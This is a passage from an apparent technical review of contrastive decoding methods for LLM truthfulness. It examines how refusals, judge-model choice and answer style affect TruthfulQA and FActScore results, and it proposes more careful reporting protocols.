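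DoLa had the opposite effect, and Chuang and colleagues don't explain why. In their analysis of LLaMA-7B, predictions for words copied from the question settled by the middle layers. If the same is true of a refusal copied from the prompt, contrasting the last layer with an upper one would do little to raise the probability of its words, which might explain the effect. The repetition penalty might also contribute, because some implementations lower the probability of words in the prompt as well as words the model has already written. Either mechanism would make refusals rarer without making the model's knowledge more accessible.

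### When a refusal counts as informative

Under greedy decoding, LLaMA-33B refused 38.1% of questions, but only 31.0% of its answers were counted as uninformative. So at least 7% of the questions got a refusal that was counted as informative.

This discrepancy is much larger on newer models. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tested several methods on two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. Their own method contrasts a model with a copy in which they have switched off its retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from earlier in the text. They find these heads by hiding a fact in a long document and recording which heads copy it into the answer. DeCoRe then scores each token as

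$$s(v) = (1+H)\log p(v) - H\log q(v)$$

where $q$ comes from the copy and $H$ is the entropy of the main model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The contrast is therefore strongest where the model is least sure. The last column again assumes that every refusal counted as true.

| Model and method | Truth | Information | Joint | Refusals | Truth among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
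| 8B, greedy | 80.7 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 65.5 |
| 8B, DoLa (lower layers) | 80.7 | 62.9 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| 8B, DoLa (upper layers) | 80.8 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 65.1 |
| 8B, DeCoRe | 79.0 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 65.7 |
| 70B, greedy | 88.7 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 53.1 | 76.0 |
| 70B, two-model contrast | 88.3 | 88.1 | 76.4 | 52.3 | 75.4 |
| 70B, DoLa (upper layers) | 89.0 | 58.4 | 47.4 | 54.7 | 75.7 |
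| 70B, DeCoRe | 89.2 | 59.7 | 49.1 | 56.8 | 75.1 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa had almost no effect on any measure. DeCoRe raised the joint score by 8.5 points, but the share of answered questions with true answers stayed at about 66%. The model gave more informative replies that were about as accurate as before.

In the 70B results, truth among answered questions stays between 75% and 76% and the refusal rate between 52% and 57%, but the joint score ranges from 47 to 76. For the two-model contrast, at least 40% of the questions must have received a refusal that counted as informative. The 10-point gain in the joint score is therefore most likely due to a change in how the model words its refusals. The estimate of truth among answered questions has a weakness, because a longer refusal might contain a false statement and so not count as true, but only a large number of such cases would hide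 a real difference in accuracy.

*PruneCD*, which contrasts a model with a copy that lacks some of its layers, describes in an appendix how such refusals arise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often replied "I have no comment" and then briefly explained its uncertainty, for example by mentioning a lack of recent data or an ambiguous question. The graders counted these replies as both truthful and informative. The appendix attributes the method's joint score of 79.0 to this behaviour. Greedy decoding scored 37.3, which makes this the largest gain among all these results.

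An explained refusal may well be more useful than a bare one, but a reader who sees the joint score double would naturally assume that the model answered many more questions correctly. Reporting separate totals for direct answers, explained refusals and bare refusals would prevent this misunderstanding.

### DoLa on other instruction-tuned models

Results for DoLa on later models disagree sharply. In the *PruneCD* experiments, it raised the joint score by about as much as it had on the original LLaMA models:

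| Model | Truth | Information | Joint (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 | 37.3 → 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 | 37.9 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 | 37.6 → 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 76.5 → 91.1 | 59.8 → 71.2 |

These joint scores multiply the average truth score by the average information score. If almost no answers were both false and uninformative, scoring each answer on both together would give a slightly smaller gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 14.7 points instead of 15.2) and larger gains on the other three models. All of the gain comes from information. DoLa raised the share of false answers by 10 to 16 points on the three Llama models, as it had by 6 points on LLaMA-33B. It made these models answer more questions, and many of the additional answers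 were false.

It isn't clear why DoLa had such a large effect here and almost none on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the tests by Gema and colleagues. The tests used different versions of the model, and *PruneCD* followed Chuang and colleagues in adding a repetition penalty of 1.2. If the penalty discourages copying the refusal from the prompt, it could account for some of the extra information. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

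Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, found very small effects. They tested DoLa on the last 417 TruthfulQA questions and on 633 questions from WikiQA, a set whose answers come from Wikipedia, again multiplying the two averages:

| Model | TruthfulQA joint | WikiQA joint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.1 → 41.1 | 50.4 → 50.0 |
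| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 → 53.3 | 68.7 → 68.8 |
| Mistral2-7B | 55.7 → 55.9 | 71.8 → 72.0 |

With 417 questions, none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Two other contrastive methods did no better overall. Context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without added context, lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1 to 4 points on all three models. Instructive decoding, which subtracts predictions made under a deliberately noisy instruction, lowered the score by 3.6 points on the smallest model, raised it by 1.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and barely changed it on Mistral.

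### A stronger contrast makes the model more cautious

Sun varied the strength of a two-model contrast on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Raising the weight on the subtracted model from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the truth score from 84% to 93%, but lowered the information score from 76% to 42% and the joint score from 66% to 40%. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious but doesn't improve its factual accuracy.

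The three scores are enough to sort the answers into four groups. The table below does this for both ends of the range and for Sun's main comparison, which covered 100 questions:

| Setting | True and informative | True, uninformative | False, informative | False, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, greedy | 59 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| Main comparison, weight 0.5 | 57 | 36 | 4 | 3 |
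| Range of strengths, weight 0.1 | 66 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Range of strengths, weight 2.0 | 40 | 53 | 2 | 5 |

In the main comparison, contrastive decoding raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93%. Most of that gain corresponds to uninformative answers shifting from false to true, while the number of true and informative answers hardly changed. Greedy decoding gave 24 answers that were neither true nor informative, which is unusual for TruthfulQA, where most uninformative answers are refusals and so count as true. The grader may have marked some refusals as false, in which case part of the increase would reflect the grading.

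Some evidence also favours the method. Informative false answers, the kind most likely to mislead someone, fell from 10 to 4, and accuracy among informative answers rose from 86% to 93%. The numbers are small, and the result is compatible with either a modest improvement in accuracy or a more cautious model that answers only the easier questions.

The two sets of figures don't fit together well. Truth is already 93% at a weight of 0.5 in the main comparison, the same as at 2.0 in the wider range, but it may simply level off. The joint score is harder to reconcile. At a weight of 0.1 it is 66%, compared with 59% for greedy decoding, yet Sun writes that no token-level method beat the 61% from sampling at a low temperature. The two experiments may have used different questions or settings. If they didn't, a weak contrast would be the best token-level method in that comparison, and Sun's conclusion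 would hold only for stronger contrasts. The fall from 66% to 40% comes from one set of results, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the general trend toward caution.

### Comparison with multiple choice and short factual questions

Several of these papers tested the same method and model on other tasks as well. TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, is a useful check because it compares the model's output with a list of accepted answers and gives no credit for refusing. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, in percentage points:

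| Method and model | Joint | MC1 | MC3 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, LLaMA-7B | +13.9 | +6.6 | +12.9 | – |
| DoLa, LLaMA-33B | +17.4 | −1.2 | +9.8 | – |
| DoLa (upper layers), Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| DoLa, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +15.2 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| DoLa, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | +11.4 | −2.8 | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| PruneCD, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +41.7 | +4.2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
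| DeCoRe, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +8.5 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| DeCoRe, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −17.4 | +4.4 | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| Two-model contrast, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +9.9 | +8.2 | +9.2 | −1.9 |

Gains on multiple choice are a poor guide to gains on generated answers. On Mistral, DoLa improved the joint score by 11 points but lowered both multiple-choice scores. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, DeCoRe improved both multiple-choice scores but lowered the joint score by 17 points. Such differences are unsurprising because refusals and their wording greatly affect the joint score, while the multiple-choice test uses fixed reference answers and doesn't let a model refuse.

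TriviaQA scores barely change. Even PruneCD, which raised the joint score on TruthfulQA by 42 points, raised the TriviaQA score by only half a point. With 11,313 questions, the standard error of a single TriviaQA score is about 0.4 points. PruneCD also gained 0.6 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. These gains may be real, but they are far smaller than the TruthfulQA result would suggest.

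The two-model contrast on Llama-3-70B-Instruct is the clearest case of TruthfulQA scores rising while factual recall gets slightly worse. It improved every TruthfulQA score in the table, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points on TriviaQA, 3.9 on Natural Questions and 3.6 on PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things.

TruthfulQA tests resistance to misconceptions, so a method could in principle help there without improving ordinary recall. But the *PruneCD* experiments also used a weaker contrast on the other tests. After a search for the best setting on each benchmark, the weight on the subtracted predictions was between 1.0 and 1.5 for TruthfulQA and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the question-answering sets. The small TriviaQA gains therefore come from a much weaker contrast than the one that doubled the joint score. Running TriviaQA at the TruthfulQA setting would show whether the stronger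 contrast reduces factual recall.

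## Scoring by judge models

DoLa's truth and information scores on TruthfulQA come from a judge model, a language model that labels each generated answer. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on two methods' answers, it will usually rank the methods correctly but understate the difference between them. But if its mistakes favor one method's style, that method's score can rise without its answers becoming more factual.

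### How the original judge was built

Lin and colleagues graded the answers in their main results by hand. To make grading cheaper for others, they fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to label answers as true or false, and named it GPT-judge. Each training example was a question, an answer and a label. About 6,900 of the answers were the benchmark's reference answers, and about 15,500 came from the models in their experiments and were labeled by human graders. They fine-tuned a similar model to judge informativeness.

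GPT-judge agreed with the human labels on 90% to 96% of answers from models not in its training data. Lin and colleagues tested it on GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose answers look very different from the others'. When trained only on answers from the GPT families, GPT-judge agreed with the human labels on 90% of UnifiedQA's answers, and the informativeness model agreed on 86.3%. None of the tested answers came from contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced a year later.

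The models were also much less truthful than current ones. The closest test to current conditions used a human participant's answers, 94% of which were true. GPT-judge was 89.5% accurate on them, so labelling every answer true would have been more accurate. If the test covered all 250 of the participant's answers, GPT-judge made about 26 mistakes. Only about 15 answers were false, so at least 11 of the mistakes were true answers marked as false.

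*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a way of shifting a model's internal activations toward truthful answers, and includes a check of GPT-judge. The researchers blindly graded LLaMA-7B's answers with and without the intervention. Compared with their grades, GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but it did not favour either set of answers, which they attribute to the intervention's small effect on style. Contrastive decoding can change style a lot, for example by turning refusals into answers, so the finding may not carry over. Chuang and colleagues also graded with a fine-tuned GPT-3, but they don't report a blind check of DoLa's answers.

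### Replacements for the GPT-3 judge

OpenAI has shut down the original GPT-3 models, including Curie, the base model for GPT-judge. The closest substitute is *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, a version of Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI trained for the same task. The institute also trained a second model to judge informativeness. It intends both judges for scoring new models' answers to TruthfulQA's fixed set of questions, and warns that they may fail on new prompts.

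Other researchers prompt a general-purpose model to grade answers. *LoFiT* (2024) uses a fixed version of GPT-4 with the benchmark's reference answers in the prompt. *TruthFlow* (2025) also uses GPT-4 and includes both correct and incorrect reference answers in the prompt.

Papers use the same names for scores from all these judges, although the judges work differently. GPT-judge was trained on the reference answers, whereas GPT-4 is given them in the prompt. A truth score of 60% from one judge may not be equivalent to 60% from another, and nobody can now run the original judge on new answers to compare them.

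Chuang and colleagues released their code and generated their TruthfulQA answers without random sampling, so another researcher should be able to reproduce the answers almost exactly. Grading them with a new judge would allow a partial comparison and show whether LLaMA-7B's truth score still rises from 30.4% to 42.1%. Until someone does this, it is safer to compare scores only within one paper.

### One set of answers, three judge settings

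Even within one paper, the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Sun graded Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers under greedy decoding and with a learned adapter called TRACE-LD, using three judge settings. The scores are the share of answers judged both truthful and informative:

| Judge | Greedy | Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt with a rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
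| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The adapter is a small network with 2.3 million parameters that adjusts the model's logits. It isn't a contrastive method, because it doesn't subtract a weaker predictor. The comparison is therefore evidence about judges, and doesn't show how DoLa or a two-model contrast would perform under the other two settings.

Sun doesn't state the sample size next to these results, but the first row matches the main 100-question comparison exactly, so they probably come from the same 100 questions. That is too few to distinguish +1 from −3. On the full benchmark of 817 questions, greedy decoding and the adapter received different verdicts on 160, or about one in five. At that rate, the standard error of a difference on 100 questions is about 4.4 points. On all 817 questions, the difference was −2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +1.1.

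The −21 is too large to be noise of this kind, because it would be 2.4 standard errors from zero even if the two sets of verdicts differed on as many questions as the totals allow. The Qwen judge evidently penalized something in the adapter's answers that the Llama judge accepted. Without human grades for the same answers, we can't tell which judge was right.

The score for greedy decoding also moved by 24 points when only the prompt to the Llama judge changed. Sun's text gives the effect of prompt wording as 7 points, which doesn't match the table. The 24-point shift is larger than any of DoLa's gains on the original LLaMA models, so the gap between LLaMA-7B's 26.9% under the GPT-3 judge and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 61% under Sun's judge is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

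### How style can change a grade

Suppose that a share $t$ of a model's answers are true, and that the judge accepts a share $s$ of the true answers and a share $f$ of the false ones. The truth score is then

$$\text{score} = t\,s + (1-t)\,f$$

With $t = 0.5$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, the score is 52.5%. If a decoding method makes false answers sound more careful and $f$ rises to 0.25, the score becomes 60%, a gain of 7.5 points without any more true answers. A judge's published accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over answers from other models in other styles.

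Hedging can raise $f$. GPT-3's answer that you "may develop arthritis" from cracking your knuckles counts as false on TruthfulQA, but a judge could easily count it as truthful because of the "may". Judges can also disagree about whether a refusal with an explanation is informative, which matters for methods that mostly change how a model refuses.

Vague wording can also help an answer get marked as true. Asked why chameleons change colour, LLaMA-33B answered under greedy decoding that they do so to blend in with their surroundings, which the GPT-3 judge marked as false. With DoLa it answered that they do it "as a form of communication and for protection", which the judge marked as true. Mentioning communication improves the answer, but a reader could take "protection" to mean camouflage, in which case the answer still includes the misconception.

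GPT-judge may also favour certain words. It was trained partly on TruthfulQA's reference answers, in which "no" and "nothing" appear far more often in true answers than in false ones. If it learned that pattern, a contrast that makes negative answers more likely would raise the generated-answer score as well as the multiple-choice scores. The two kinds of score would then confirm each other less than they seem to.

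Longer answers tend to look more informative but contain more chances for error. Sun tried to control for length and refusals. The adapter's one-point advantage fell to half a point among answers of similar length and became a 2.2-point deficit when refusals were excluded. These changes are too small to establish anything with only 100 questions.

Another of Sun's controls is more convincing. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, its score rose from 61% to 75%, while its average response shrank from 554 characters to 245. A preference for long answers can't explain that gain. Papers on contrastive decoding could also report average response lengths.

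### GPT-4 as a judge of longer answers

Chuang and colleagues also compared DoLa with ordinary decoding on Vicuna QA, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots. They sampled an answer from each method and had GPT-4 rate both. They report that DoLa did notably better, especially on the 13B and 33B models, and attribute this to more factual responses.

An appendix gives reason to doubt that explanation. Chuang and colleagues repeated the ratings with an instruction to consider only grammar and cohesiveness and to ignore factual accuracy. The average scores, out of 10, were:

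| Model | Ordinary decoding → DoLa | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.44 → 6.96 | +0.52 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.06 → 7.98 | +0.92 |
| LLaMA-33B | 6.89 → 7.84 | +0.95 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8.04 → 8.01 | −0.03 |

Chuang and colleagues use these scores to show that DoLa doesn't damage the quality of the text, and the scores support that. But the differences are largest on the 13B and 33B models, where DoLa also did best in the main comparison. GPT-4 may have preferred DoLa's answers in that comparison largely because they were better written. This would fit one of the published examples, in which LLaMA-33B without DoLa was asked what would have happened if Columbus had not discovered the Americas, and ended several points with almost the same clause about changing the course of history. GPT-4 may also have been unable to fully ignore the facts when told to, so the quality ratings may partly reflect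 accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 80 pairs of biographies, each with one written using ICD and one using greedy decoding. It rated ICD's version more factual in 32 pairs, less factual in 17 and equal in 31. Excluding ties, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven slightly less than 5% of the time. ICD led by only two biographies on grammar and by two on staying on topic. A general preference for the method's writing is therefore a less likely explanation for ICD's result than for DoLa's, but ICD's result is still only modest evidence of better accuracy.

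The published prompt requires GPT-4 to choose one of the two outputs, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how 31 ties arose. They may have run each comparison in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. If so, GPT-4's factuality verdict changed with the order in 39% of the pairs. If they used only one order, a bias toward the first or second output could have affected the result.

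The prompt also contains no reference text, so GPT-4 had to rely on what it learned in training. In one published example, greedy decoding gave the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov's birth year as 1904 and ICD corrected it to 1900. GPT-4 could recognize the correction only if it had learned the date. It is probably less reliable on obscure people, and the model writing the biography is also more likely to make mistakes about them.

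### Judging with and without a reference answer

Giving the judge a correct answer makes the task easier, because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. They measured how well it works with Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $C$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often they mark answers as correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

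They first graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a rule-based program can check the answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program:

| Grading method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, with the correct answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-v3, without it | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option checked separately | 0.43 |
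| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| The option with the highest probability | 0.07 |

Giving the judge a reference answer mattered more than the judge's size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference answer did far better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. Since about half of the answers were correct, a $\pi$ of 0.72 means agreement on roughly 86% of them, and a $\pi$ of 0.98 means agreement on 99%.

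The last row of the table is also relevant to contrastive decoding, because MC1 uses essentially the same procedure. On these problems, whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability barely predicted whether it would write a correct answer. The link may be stronger on TruthfulQA, where a model doesn't need to work through a calculation first.

Chandak and colleagues then had people grade 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions. Recent models that were given a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without one did clearly worse, and over 80% of the errors made by two strong judges came from accepting wrong answers as correct. In the formula above, these errors correspond to a high $f$, the quantity that a change of style can influence.

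By the same measure, GPT-judge's 89.5% accuracy on the human participant's answers is unimpressive. Because 94% of the answers were true, that accuracy corresponds to a $\pi$ of at most about 0.47. $\pi$ is a harsh measure when nearly all answers have the same label, but it shows how little high accuracy means in that situation.

The 0.98 doesn't transfer directly to TruthfulQA. Chandak and colleagues kept only natural-language questions with a single correct answer, while TruthfulQA lists several true and false answers per question, and a model's answer may match none of them. They also didn't test whether the judge would wrongly mark an answer correct when it is vague or offers several possibilities, and contrastive decoding might produce more such answers.

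### What a sound protocol reports

Judge models are still hard to avoid. The DoLa comparison on four LLaMA sizes involved almost 9,000 answers (11 sets of 817). One person would need about 150 hours to grade them at a minute each, and Chandak and colleagues' graders took longer than a minute per answer. A fixed judge with no random sampling also applies the same standard to every answer, which is hard for a person to do. A recent model given a reference answer can reach excellent agreement with people. If the model is open, its developer also can't withdraw it, as OpenAI did with Curie.

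Sun recommends scoring the same answers with judges from at least two model families and with at least two prompts. Sun also recommends reporting separate results for answers of similar length and for non-refusals, calculating confidence intervals from paired answers, and using at least three random seeds. A paper should also name the exact version of the judge, publish its prompt, say whether the judge saw reference answers, and report results for both orders in pairwise comparisons. Publishing the generated answers would let others grade them again if the judge becomes unavailable.

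Sun's checklist leaves out human grading, which is a serious gap because two judges can agree and both be wrong. People should grade a random sample of answers from each method without knowing which method produced them. The paper should then report, for each method, how often the judge accepted false answers and rejected true ones. Grading 200 answers from each of two methods would take about seven hours at a minute per answer. If the judge's overall error rate is near 10%, the standard error of the difference between methods would be about 3 points. That is enough to detect a bias as large as the Qwen judge's possible 21 points, but checking a claimed gain of 2 or 3 points would require a much larger sample.

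## Factual precision of long biographies

A TruthfulQA answer is usually a sentence or two, but a biography can contain more than 40 separate claims, some true and some false. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, so the judge model has reference text for each one. Contrastive decoding improves scores much less on FActScore than on TruthfulQA, and most of the changes are hard to separate from changes in which people the model produces biographies for.

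### From a biography to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models to "Tell me a bio of" a named person and graded each reply in three steps. A language model splits every sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A search tool then finds up to five passages on the person's Wikipedia page that are relevant to the claim. Finally, a second language model, the checker, reads the passages and decides whether the claim is true or false. The score for a biography $y$ with claims $A_y$ is the share that Wikipedia supports:

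$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is supported}\}$$

FActScore is the average of these shares over the set $R$ of people the model wrote about:

$$\mathrm{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} f(y_x)$$

FActScore gives a biography with 20 claims the same weight as one with 60 and leaves out refusals. It assumes that whether the reference source supports a claim is never debatable, that all claims are equally important and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions fairly well.

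According to its documentation (Min, 2023), the released software lowers the score of any biography with fewer than ten claims, or roughly two sentences, unless the user turns this penalty off. It doesn't look for refusals by default, and its optional general-purpose detector only recognizes replies that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more". The software would grade any other refusal as a very short biography, so the reported share of refusals depends partly on the detector.

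### How far the checker is from human graders

Human fact-checkers graded biographies of 183 people by three systems: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Two fact-checkers graded a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. Min and colleagues compared the human scores with those from several automatic checkers, including the two they recommend:

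| System | Human graders | ChatGPT as checker | LLaMA-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 72.3 | 61.6 |

The FActScore abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but that holds only with the better checker for each system. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT as the checker for ICD, and its scores in that paper's tests are too high by 0.8 to 6.8 points. Most of its mistakes come from accepting claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

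The ChatGPT checker's error varies between systems, so it doesn't fully cancel out when two methods are compared. The checker scored PerplexityAI 7.2 points above ChatGPT, whereas the human graders scored it 13.2 points above. The gap between ChatGPT and InstructGPT was 17.5 points with the checker and 15.8 with the human graders. Two decoding methods on the same model produce much more similar text than these three systems do, so the error should cancel better, though nobody has measured how much better.

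The two checkers also rank closely matched models differently. Their scores correlate at 0.99 across 12 models, but mainly because the models range from about 17 to 73. GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT with one checker (73.1 to 71.6) and lower with the other (59.9 to 60.4). The order of Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots built on LLaMA, also reverses at both 7B and 13B. In all three pairs, the two models score within 1.5 points of each other with both checkers.

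### How refusals raise the score

Suppose a model writes about four of ten people and averages 0.64 on them. If it also wrote about the other six and averaged 0.30, its score would fall to

$$\frac{4 \times 0.64 + 6 \times 0.30}{10} = 0.436$$

The first four biographies are the same in both cases. The model has only stopped refusing the harder requests.

Refusals matter a lot on FActScore because the list includes many obscure people. Min and colleagues sampled evenly from five levels of fame, and ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the least known. A model that refuses when it lacks information will mostly skip the people who would have lowered its average.

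Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat models on a list of 500 people. The last column below is the response ratio multiplied by the score, or the average score if every refusal counted as zero. The row for true biographies gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after further training on 3,500 factual biographies.

| Model and method | Response ratio (%) | Claims per biography | FActScore | Refusals as zero |
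|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 37.5 | 45.7 | 63.8 | 23.9 |
| 7B, DoLa | 40.7 | 48.7 | 61.3 | 24.9 |
| 7B, ICD | 36.1 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 23.9 |
| 7B, trained on true biographies | 99.5 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| 13B, greedy | 77.0 | 37.6 | 52.5 | 40.4 |
| 13B, two-model contrast | 74.2 | 39.8 | 53.5 | 39.7 |
| 70B, greedy | 50.5 | 42.8 | 64.4 | 32.5 |
| 70B, two-model contrast | 62.2 | 48.7 | 60.3 | 37.5 |

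Counting refusals as zero is too harsh, since it treats an honest "I don't know" like a biography with no true claims. But the two columns show that the treatment of refusals can change which model ranks higher. Under greedy decoding, the 13B model scores 11 points below the 7B model on FActScore but 16 points above it when refusals count as zero. The 13B model could have been as accurate as the 7B model on the people both wrote about if it scored about 42% on the people only it wrote about.

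The model trained on true biographies is the most extreme case. Its FActScore fell by 35 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training caused more serious hallucinations. But the share of requests it answered also rose from 37.5% to nearly 100%, and it scores higher than the original model when refusals count as zero.

Refusals probably don't explain the whole drop. If the trained model had still scored 63.8% on the people the chat model wrote about, it would have had to score only 7.5% on everyone else, which is implausibly low because even a mostly invented biography tends to get a few simple facts right. If it scored 20% on everyone else, its score on the people the chat model wrote about would be about 43%. In that case, about 21 of the 35 points would be a real loss of accuracy and 14 would come from answering harder requests.

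### ICD's gain of 2.5 points

ICD raised the model's FActScore by 2.5 points, but raised its multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA by 8.7 to 14.5 points. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the relative reduction in errors was also smaller on FActScore. ICD cut the share of unsupported claims by about 7%, from 36.2% to 33.7%, and the share of questions failed on MC1 by 14%, from 62.4% to 53.7%.

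Some of the difference may come from the settings. For biographies, Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight on the main model and turned on the plausibility constraint, both of which limit the contrast's effect. They chose these settings in preliminary experiments on FActScore itself, so the reported gain may be slightly inflated. Biographies also depend more on knowledge. If a model never learned where an obscure politician went to school, there may be no correct answer among its likely next words for the contrast to promote.

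The gain is also small enough that a few refusals could account for it. ICD's response ratio was 1.4 percentage points lower than greedy decoding's, or about seven people out of 500. If greedy decoding scored 30% on seven such people, leaving them out would raise its average from 63.8 to 65.1, about half of ICD's gain. If it scored zero on them, its average would rise to 66.3, equal to ICD's score. This is why the two methods tie at 23.9 when refusals count as zero.

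A rough count of claims is more favourable to ICD. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 1,090 supported and 620 unsupported claims per 100 people with greedy decoding, and about 1,120 and 570 with ICD. Refusing seven people in 500 could account for much of the fall in unsupported claims, but not for the slight rise in supported ones.

Some direct evidence also suggests that the contrast acts on false content. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the contrast to favour the hallucinating model, they got a fluent biography of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov with an invented birthplace and a childhood nickname, "Professor". The hallucinating model had evidently learned to fabricate, but this doesn't show that subtracting its predictions removes the errors the main model makes on its own. The reversed biography is also only a single published example.

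### The sampling error

About 188 biographies contribute to the greedy score and about 180 to ICD's. These counts are approximate because 37.5% and 36.1% of 500 people are not whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or how much scores vary between biographies, so estimating the error requires an assumption about that variation.

If the standard deviation between biographies is 20 points, which seems moderate given how much precision varies with the subject's fame, the standard error of each average is about 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is then 2.1 points, so ICD's gain would be only 1.2 standard errors.

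However, the two methods were tested on mostly the same people, and someone who is hard for one is probably hard for the other. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points and the gain would be just over two standard errors. Errors also cluster within a biography, since a model that gets someone's profession wrong often produces further false claims about their career. Treating all 17,000 or so claims as independent would therefore give too small a standard error, 0.7 points.

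The gain might be real, but the published figures aren't enough to establish it. Min and colleagues tested how much scores change with the choice of people and found the variation low overall, but they were ranking 13 systems whose scores mostly differed by much more than this gain. A better analysis of ICD would use only the people both methods wrote about, take the difference between each person's two scores and calculate the standard error of those differences. This would also deal with the refusals.

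### DoLa and two-model contrast

DoLa lowered the 7B model's score by 2.5 points, as much as ICD raised it. But with DoLa, the model also wrote biographies of 16 more people than with greedy decoding. If it was equally accurate on the original people and scored 32% on the new ones, the average would fall by exactly 2.5 points. The result is weak evidence that DoLa makes biographies less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also used an unusual version of DoLa that gives the final layer double weight, as they did for the main model in ICD. The original formula has no such weight.

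The two-model contrast made little difference at 13B. The score rose from 52.5 to 53.5, but the response ratio fell by 2.8 points. The method did slightly worse than greedy decoding when refusals were counted as zero.

At 70B, the score fell from 64.4 to 60.3, but the model wrote biographies of 62% of the people instead of 51%. If the additional biographies averaged 43%, they would account for the entire fall. For every 100 people asked about, supported claims rose from roughly 1,390 to 1,830 and unsupported claims from roughly 770 to 1,200. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the value of a true one. DoLa had a similar effect on LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA, where the model also answered more questions and made more false statements.

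Zhang and colleagues point out that ICD raises the 7B model's score above the 70B model's, 66.3 to 64.4. But the 70B model wrote biographies of about 40% more people, and many of the additional ones were probably obscure. A fair comparison would again need to score both models on the same people.

### DHI's higher score

Guo and colleagues report a score of 68.1 for DHI, with a response ratio of 41.2% and 49.9 claims per biography. Unlike ICD, DHI was more precise than greedy decoding while writing about more people. If DHI had only matched greedy decoding on the people they both covered, and had covered everyone greedy decoding did, its additional biographies would have had to score 112%, which is impossible. So DHI must have either improved on some of the people greedy decoding covered, or refused some of them and written about easier ones instead.

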